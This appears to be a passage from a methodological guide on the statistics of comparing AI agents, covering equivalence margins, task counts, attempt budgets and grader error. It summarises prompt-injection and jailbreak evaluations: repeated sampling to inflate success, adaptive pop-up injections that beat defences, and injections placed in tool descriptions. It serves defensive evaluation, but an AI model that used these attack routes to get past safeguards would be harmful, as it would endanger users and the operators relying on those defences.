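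They call this figure an exclusion bound, not a declaration of equivalence, because they derived it from the data. They call another experiment, with a bound of 0.427, inconclusive because an effect that large could matter. An exclusion bound is still worth reporting when nobody set a margin in advance. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, likewise reports an upper bound on how well eight language models can tell that someone has altered their internal computation, rather than reporting only that the models did no better than chance.

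Small losses can also add up over several versions. If each new version of an agent is allowed an attack success rate up to 3 points higher than the last, five updates could raise the rate by almost 15 points without any version failing its test. Comparing every version with the same reference agent prevents this.

### Separate margins for security and accuracy

Attack success and task accuracy each need their own margin, and two agents can be called comparable overall only if they meet both. A combined score could hide a serious loss of accuracy behind a gain in security, because an agent that refuses most requests will also resist most attacks.

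Evaluators who require both scores to pass don't need to correct for multiple comparisons. If the systems aren't comparable, at least one test should fail, and that test passes wrongly at most 5% of the time, so the chance of a false claim of comparability is also at most 5%. Evaluators would need to correct if they planned to claim comparability when either score passed.

Requiring both scores to pass lowers the chance of showing that two agents are comparable. If the agents are the same, and each score has an independent 80% chance of passing, both will pass only 64% of the time. Raising that to about 80% requires a 90% chance for each score, which takes about a quarter more tasks.

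### How many tasks equivalence requires

The number of tasks needed to show that two systems are comparable depends on the margin and on the share of discordant tasks, meaning those on which the systems' outcomes differ. If the true difference is zero and D is the discordant share, the standard error of the paired difference over n tasks is √(D/n).

The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, and the observed difference will usually be a little above or below zero. For an 80% chance of passing, it can be too high 10% of the time and too low 10% of the time, which adds 1.282 standard errors. The margin therefore has to be at least 2.926 standard errors, and solving for n gives:

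n = 8.56 × D / m²

Exactly one of A and B is correct on 14% of tasks, so a margin of 5 points requires 8.56 × 0.14 / 0.05², or 480 tasks. A margin of 2 points requires about 3,000.

| Discordant share | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 2-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% (attack success for A and B) | 250 | 700 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
| 14% (accuracy for A and B) | 480 | 1,330 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
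| 30% | 1,030 | 2,850 | 6,420 | 25,700 |

With 300 tasks and 14% discordance, two agents with identical true accuracy would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin about half the time. They would almost never pass with a 2-point margin, because the 90% interval would extend about 3.6 points on either side of the estimated difference.

The required number of tasks grows quickly if the agents differ slightly. With a true difference of 2 points and a margin of 5, the true difference is only 3 points from the margin, and the requirement doubles from 480 tasks to about 960. Showing non-inferiority takes fewer tasks because the interval has to stay within the margin on only one side. If the true difference is zero, the factor of 8.56 falls to 6.18, and a 5-point margin requires about 350 tasks.

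Evaluators can use a small pilot to estimate the discordant share, which is the fraction of tasks where one system succeeds and the other fails. Some of this disagreement comes from run-to-run variation. Averaging several runs of each task reduces that variation, so fewer tasks are needed to show that the systems are comparable.

### An audit of equivalence claims

Developers often compress language models by storing their numbers less precisely to make them cheaper to run, then describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated a margin in advance. Ten came with no number, and the other six came with only a measured result, such as the share of the original accuracy that the compressed model kept. None of the sources released question-by-question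 results for the tasks behind the claim, so readers couldn't run a paired test.

Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and he considers several very probably correct. The sources gave no margins, so he applied a 2-point margin. Eleven claims came with enough information to assess, and only one used fewer questions than his formula requires. The main problem the audit found is therefore the missing margins and results, more than benchmark size.

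However, Singh's formula requires too few questions. It uses 6.18 where an equivalence test needs 8.56, so for 14% discordance and a 2-point margin it gives 2,164 questions instead of about 3,000. Singh describes this as 80% power when the true difference is zero, but 80% is the chance of passing each one-sided test. The two tests fail on different samples, so both pass only 60% of the time. Under the larger requirement, more of the 11 claims might rest on too few questions.

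He also collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. Of the 1,398 older ones, 4.9% showed equivalence within 2 points, 26.5% showed a detectable difference, and 69.2% showed neither. Among the 309 newer ones, which involve gentler compression, the undecided share was 77.7%. Nearly all the undecided cases could accurately have been reported as "no significant difference", but none supported a claim of equivalence within 2 points.

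Two models with equal scores can also differ on many individual questions. In 145 comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. Singh's clearest example compares two methods of compressing the same model, on 1,000 maths questions. Their scores were 0.58 points apart, but on 17.7% of questions one version was right and the other wrong. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.24 to 1.34 points. By the 8.56 formula, a test with a 2-point margin would need about 3,800 questions.

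The number of questions needed depends on how often the two systems disagree, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily need more questions. Models in Singh's collection typically disagreed on 14% of questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but on only 4.8% in GPQA, a harder science test. GPQA would therefore need about a third as many questions for the same margin.

### A detectable difference within the margin

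Two systems can be equivalent even when the difference between them is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models solve logic puzzles equally well in English and Korean. It set a margin of 10 points in advance, matching the tolerance used to define the puzzles' difficulty levels. For the 12 models that scored above a minimum level, accuracy in English ranged from 2.7 points lower to 5.0 points higher than in Korean, and all 12 passed the equivalence test after Holm's correction.

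Three of the puzzle types used the same underlying puzzles in both languages, which allowed a paired test on 900 puzzles. McNemar's test detected a difference between the languages for four models, but no difference was larger than 4.8 points, and all four models also passed the paired equivalence test. Choi and colleagues describe them as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent" and add that equivalence within 10 points doesn't mean equal accuracy.

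That margin suits a question about puzzle difficulty, but it would be far too wide for most security claims. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 49.5% of all the directly translated puzzles in English and 44.5% in Korean. If those were the attack success rates of two agents, few customers would call them comparable.

### Rankings that a leaderboard can't resolve

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, asked whether public leaderboards have enough questions to support their rankings. For each pair of models, he calculated how many questions would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the observed one. He calls a pair unresolved if the leaderboard has fewer questions than that. On one leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairs were unresolved. On another, with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 pairs of adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved, and this rose to 6 when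 he accounted for questions being grouped by subject.

Kotawala stresses that a ratio below 1 does not mean that two models are equal. For agents A and B, the ratio is 1.01 for accuracy but 0.21 for attack success. Confirming a 2-point difference in attack success would take about 1,400 tasks, so we can't tell from the benchmark which agent is more secure.

An unresolved pair can still pass an equivalence test. On 10,042 questions about everyday situations, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B scored 0.46 points apart. The exact p-value was 0.054, and Kotawala's ratio was about one half. The 90% interval for the difference is roughly 0.1 to 0.8 points, so someone who had set a 1-point margin in advance could have called the models comparable. The large number of questions makes the interval narrow enough to support that conclusion, which the high p-value alone would not justify.

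### Two comparisons from agent security

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) compares two systems that restrict what an agent can do. In their system, ELBA, the agent writes small programs, and the computer refuses to run any that don't fit the permitted types of action. In CaMeL, the agent must write its whole plan before it reads any untrusted data. Zhou and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo's Slack suite, with and without security policies that restrict where data can go. The table gives some of the results without attacks.

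| Model | Policies | ELBA | CaMeL | 95% interval, ELBA minus CaMeL (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | On | 10 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 2.9 to 41.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | On | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 | −7.4 to 34.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | Off | 16 of 21 | 16 of 21 | −16.9 to 16.9 |
| GPT 5.4 | Off | 16 of 21 | 17 of 21 | −24.0 to 14.5 |

The result in the second row supports neither a difference nor comparability, because ELBA's completion rate could be 7 points lower than CaMeL's or 34 points higher. The systems' separate Wilson intervals, 24.5% to 63.5% and 13.8% to 50.0%, overlap by about 25 points, so a reader who relied on overlap might call the systems comparable. In the third row, the scores are identical, but the difference could still be almost 17 points in either direction.

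Zhou and colleagues claim that ELBA completes more tasks, not that the systems are comparable. The 105 attack cases give better support for that claim. With Opus 4.8 and policies on, ELBA led by 18 points under the simplest attack, with an interval from 9.9 to 25.8. But the 105 cases reuse 21 user tasks, so this interval is probably too narrow.

On security, neither system let through an attack in any of the 105 cases, with any of the models. The paired interval would run from 0 to 0, so the rule of three is a better guide. If the cases are independent, it puts each attack success rate below about 2.9%, so the difference between the two is also below that limit. This would just meet a 3-point margin, but the cases share tasks and injections, which makes the real limit higher.

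The defence *Prismata* hides or disables parts of a web page that an agent doesn't need for its task. In its main tests, it cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 29.9% of tasks without the defence and 26.6% with it, averaged over three runs. The paper says the defence "preserves most" of the agent's usefulness.

This is literally true, since 26.6 is 89% of 29.9, but the paper states no margin for an acceptable loss. Non-inferiority is the right test because nobody would object if the defence raised accuracy. The observed drop of 3.3 points exceeds a 3-point margin. For a 5-point margin, the standard deviations over the three runs (1.4 points without the defence and 0.3 with it) give a 90% interval for the drop of roughly 1.0 to 5.6 points, which extends just past the margin. That interval covers only variation between runs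 on the same tasks. Many users would gladly accept a 5-point loss for such a large gain in security, but that doesn't make the two completion rates equivalent.

### Overlap as a rough screen

Readers often have only two separate intervals and no task-level results, so they can use overlap as a rough screen. A clear gap between the intervals suggests a real difference, unless successes are rare. If the intervals overlap, the comparison needs a paired analysis.

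Separate intervals can occasionally support comparability too, but the reader has to look at the ends that are furthest apart:

1. Subtract B's lower end from A's upper end.
2. Subtract A's lower end from B's upper end.
3. If both results are smaller than a margin set in advance, the systems are equivalent within that margin.

This check works for any correlation between the systems' results, because the paired standard error is never larger than the sum of the two separate ones. It is very strict. The furthest ends of the intervals for agents A and B are 17.1 points apart for accuracy and 7.8 for attack success, so the check fails for both measures. It can succeed on a large benchmark where, for example, two systems score 62.0% and 62.3% and each interval extends 1 point either way, which puts the furthest ends 2.3 points apart. The intervals also have to suit low success rates and account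 for tasks that share a website.

### Wording for each result

A report should give the difference between the two systems, its confidence interval, the number of tasks and the margin, and should use "comparable" only for equivalence. The examples below use the results for A and B where possible and otherwise use two invented agents, C and D.

| Result | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Difference detected, equivalence not shown | "A completed 6.0 points more of the 300 shared tasks than B (95% interval 1.8 to 10.2). The true difference may exceed our 5-point margin." |
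| No difference detected, equivalence not shown | "We did not detect a difference in attack success (B minus A: −2.0 points, 95% interval −5.1 to 1.1). The data do not show that the agents are comparable within 3 points." |
| Non-inferiority only | "B's attack success rate is not higher than A's by 3 points or more (90% interval for B minus A: −4.6 to 0.6). B may be more secure." |
| Equivalence | "C and D are comparable in accuracy within the 5-point margin we set before testing (C minus D: 0.5 points, 90% interval −2.1 to 3.1)." |
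| Difference detected within the margin | "C is slightly more accurate than D (2.0 points, 90% interval 0.5 to 3.5), but the difference is within our 5-point margin." |
| No margin set in advance | "The 90% interval for C minus D runs from −4.0 to 6.0 points. We set no margin, so we make no claim that the agents are comparable." |

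## Comparability problems that no interval measures

Two agents can pass an equivalence test with a narrow margin and still not be comparable, because their scores may measure different things. For example, one agent may have faced ten attempts per attack and the other a single attempt, or an automated grader may miss more successful attacks on one agent than on the other. A confidence interval covers only random error in the score as the evaluator defined it, so adding tasks would narrow both intervals without correcting either problem.

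### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Their examples are jailbreaks, but they apply the argument to other kinds of attack as well. It has four steps:

1. An observed rate describes only the attacks that the researchers ran. If attack T succeeded 65% of the time and attack C 40%, T did better in that experiment.
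2. The claim that T is the better attack, or that one system is safer than another, goes beyond the experiment. It concerns underlying probabilities of success, which the observed rates only estimate.
3. Such a probability has a definite meaning only if the researchers state what counts as success, which attacker goals they are sampling, what conditions the attacker works under, and how they combine several attempts at one goal into a single result.
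4. Two observed rates support the claim if comparing the two probabilities would be good evidence for it (**conceptual coherence**) and if each rate accurately measures its own probability (**measurement validity**).

A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be comparing two different quantities, however many patients it had. Chouldechova and colleagues find a similar mismatch in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reports that its jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older method on 31%. The new method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the most promising one, while the older method got a single response. If each response to a request had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The older method may still be worse, but comparing these two rates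 isn't enough to establish that.

To test repetition without any jailbreak, Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with its randomness set high, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best scored 88% on this model and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but repetition alone may explain much of the success of the more sophisticated methods.

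The requests in that earlier comparison also had a validity problem. Ten of them were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one would clearly break the rules, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A system can therefore get a high "attack success rate" on these requests while behaving acceptably.

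Testing two agents on the same benchmark with the same settings removes mismatches in goals and attempts, but the results may still not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the same grader can make different errors on different systems.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

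1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With a 5% chance per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 3% | 26.3% | 78.2% | 95.2% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 99.4% |

Rates of 5% and 40% in two papers could therefore describe the same agent.

A reader usually can't convert a single-attempt success rate into a rate over several attempts, because the average doesn't show how the chance of success varies between attacks. Suppose one agent has a 5% chance of falling for every attack, while another always falls for one attack in twenty and never for the rest. Both have an attack success rate of 5% on a single attempt, but after ten attempts at each attack the rates are 40% and 5%. An equivalence test on single attempts would find no difference.

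Real agents seem to fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, researchers at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five injection tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost 100%, so some attacks must fail nearly every time.

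The rule for combining attempts matters as much as their number. *The Great Pretender* counts a jailbreak as successful only if every attempt works, because it studies how reliable attacks are. If each of five independent attempts has a 50% chance of working, the success rate is 97% when one success is enough and 3% when all five must succeed.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods by changing how many responses each was allowed per request. On 50 requests to one model, the first method succeeded on 32% with one response, and the second succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. The change also cut the second method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

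*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing several attempt budgets before the evaluation and reporting the success rate at each. *Fair ASR* (2026) does this for jailbreaks by giving every method the same maximum number of calls to the target model and plotting the success rate after each call. Such a curve would distinguish the two agents with the same 5% rate. Methods with equal calls can still differ in effort, because some also use other models or a lot of computation to prepare each attempt.

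### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses the same text against every system, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared the two on copies of pages from ten websites. Their attacks are pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, and an attack succeeds if the agent takes a specified harmful step, such as requesting a malicious file.

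For the adaptive version, a language model revised each pop-up for up to ten rounds using feedback from the defence. Zhang and colleagues then ran the selected version three more times. They also tested openly malicious pop-ups from an older benchmark. The table gives attack success rates for an agent that sees a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields.

| Defence | Older pop-ups | New fixed pop-ups | Adaptive pop-ups |
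|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-0.8B | 0.0% | 88.7% | 95.4% |
| WARD-2B | 0.0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| DeAction | 0.0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| SnapGuard | 0.0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |

The four defences look identical on the older pop-ups. With 57 cases, the Clopper-Pearson interval for each defence would run from 0% to 6.3% if the cases were independent. The rates on the new pop-ups are all above 6.3%.

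SnapGuard does far better than DeAction against the new fixed pop-ups but worse against the adaptive ones. SnapGuard's 15.9% rate on the fixed pop-ups has a 95% interval of about ±5 points if the 180 pages are independent. That interval describes how the rate would vary with similar fixed pop-ups, not with an attacker who adapts. Zhang and colleagues note that their adaptive rates aren't upper limits, because they allowed only one short search per page.

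Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, made a similar comparison on three of AgentDojo's four suites, with 389 attack cases. A language model wrote new injections over six rounds. It knew only how many times each earlier version had succeeded, not which defence it faced. These are some of the results for an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | AgentDojo's fixed attack | Generated attacks |
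|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |

PIGuard has the lowest rate against the fixed attack and the second-highest against generated attacks. PIGuard and ProtectAI screen for text that looks like an injected instruction, so new wording can get past them. DRIFT also restricts which actions the agent may take, which limits the damage when an injection gets through.

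Adaptive evaluation exposes each defence to different text but keeps the attacker's method and budget the same. This is a better basis for claims about real attackers than identical text, because real attackers can also change their wording. A more serious problem is that a poor search makes a defence look strong. Ma and colleagues found several cases, mostly with weak defences, where generated attacks did worse than the fixed one. They attribute this to their rule that a generated injection must differ from every attack the search started from.

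Giving the search more information doesn't always raise the attack's success rate. When Ma and colleagues also gave the language model the reasons for each failure and details of PIGuard's internal scoring, the rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. Doubling the search to twelve rounds raised it to 30.8%. Evaluators should therefore treat an adaptive rate as a lower limit on what a capable attacker could achieve, and report it with the search budget and the rate for the fixed attack.

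### Attacks that no longer work

AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against an undefended agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The attack success rate was therefore near zero for every defence that Ma and colleagues added to that agent, whether or not the defence helped. Sharma and colleagues met the same problem in *Ajar*.

Suppose one defence blocks half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and another blocks nine-tenths:

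| Success rate with no defence | Defence that blocks half | Defence that blocks nine-tenths | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5% | 20 |
| 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.03% | 0.12 |

The outdated attack would most likely fail against both defences in all 389 cases. If the cases were independent, each attack success rate would have an upper limit of 0.9%, so the defences would be equivalent within a one-point margin. That conclusion would be correct for the outdated attack but would not show how the defences compare against an attack that works.

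A near-zero attack success rate still shows that an attacker who copies a well-known text will probably fail. To show whether a test can distinguish defences, a report should include the rate for the undefended agent. If that rate is also near zero, the evaluator needs a stronger attack before comparing defences.

Comparisons between models need stronger attacks because a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded against it 11% of the time. Specialists then developed new attacks for this model on some of the user tasks and tested them on others, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

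### Where the injection appears

An agent reads text from several places, including the results its tools return and the descriptions that explain what each tool does. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put exactly the same injection in one place or the other and tested 13 models on AgentDojo. These are three of the average attack success rates across the four suites:

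| Model | Injection in a tool's result | Injection in a tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |

Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order when the injection moved. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half the pairs would change order, so a model's rank in one test barely predicted its rank in the other.

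A confidence interval for injections in one location can miss a much higher success rate in another, and GPT-5.4 is the clearest example. None of the 403 injections in tool results succeeded against it, which gives an upper limit of 0.9% on the success rate if the injections are independent. When the injection was in a tool's description, 18% to 41% succeeded, depending on the suite.

Some reversals involve models with similar rates, whose order could easily change by chance. Moving the injection also changed the apparent risk of many models only slightly. For the median model, the higher of its two rates was only 1.4 points above the rate for tool results. All the main results use one style of injection, and another style might produce different reversals.

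Sakib and colleagues report two bootstrap intervals for the 44.9%. The main text gives 39.7% to 52.6%, and the appendix, which resamples pairs of models, gives 33.3% to 57.7%. Each model belongs to 12 of the 78 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and even the wider interval may be too narrow for a claim about other models.

The attack success rate can also depend on when the agent encounters the injection. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, with 20 trials for each position. The attack success rate was 60% when the injection was in the first tool result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and 0% in the fourth. Two benchmarks with the same injections could therefore give very different rates if one places them later in the task.

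### Errors by automated graders

A grader can count a failed attack as a success or overlook a real one. Let a be the true attack success rate, FP the share of failed attacks that the grader counts as successes, and FN the share of successful attacks that it misses. On average, the observed rate is:

observed rate = (1 − FN) × a + FP × (1 − a)

This is the same as FP + (1 − FN − FP) × a. If the grader has the same error rates on two systems, FP cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one observed rate from the other. The true difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − FN − FP. With FP at 10% and FN at 20%, the factor is 0.7:

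| | True rate | Average observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 12% | 18.4% |
| System 2 | 8% | 15.6% |
| Difference (points) | 4.0 | 2.8 |

With a margin of 3 points, these systems aren't comparable. But a large enough benchmark would probably show that they are equivalent, because the observed difference is inside the margin. The same formula applies to task accuracy.

Grading errors can also make equally vulnerable systems look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both succeed half the time, and the grader judges 80% of results correctly on each. On the first system, it misses 24% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it misses 10% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes. The observed success rates are therefore 46% and 60%. Testing on more tasks would only make this false 14-point difference more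 statistically significant.

The choice of grader can change how attacks rank. Nguyen and colleagues graded eight jailbreak methods in three ways, including a keyword check that counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Attacks that translate the request into a less widely spoken language scored 96.0% on this check, the highest of the eight. When a language model graded whether the answers were specific and convincing, the same attacks scored 2.7%, the lowest. Many of the answers only translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they could not measure either grader's error rate because they had no independently labelled answers.

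The more times an attack is attempted, the more likely the grader is to record at least one false success. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, an agent that resists all 100 attempts at an attack has a 63% chance of being recorded as compromised at least once. Comparing agents over many attempts therefore requires a much more accurate grader than comparing them on single attempts.

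Checks written as ordinary programs can be wrong too. Sakib and colleagues corrected three of AgentDojo's banking checks, which had missed attacks that reached their goal in an unexpected way. CAISI also fixed bugs in the benchmark's scenarios. Scores from before and after such corrections may not be comparable, so a report should name the benchmark version and any changes to it.

If evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can reverse the formula:

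estimated true rate = (observed rate − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

For System 1, this gives (18.4% − 10%) / 0.7, or 12%. The correction widens the interval by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, even when the error rates are known exactly. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the error rates by checking a sample of results by hand, and a bootstrap can include that uncertainty by resampling the hand-checked results as well. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's performance separately for each system and attack method, since an average error rate would hide the differences that distort a comparison.
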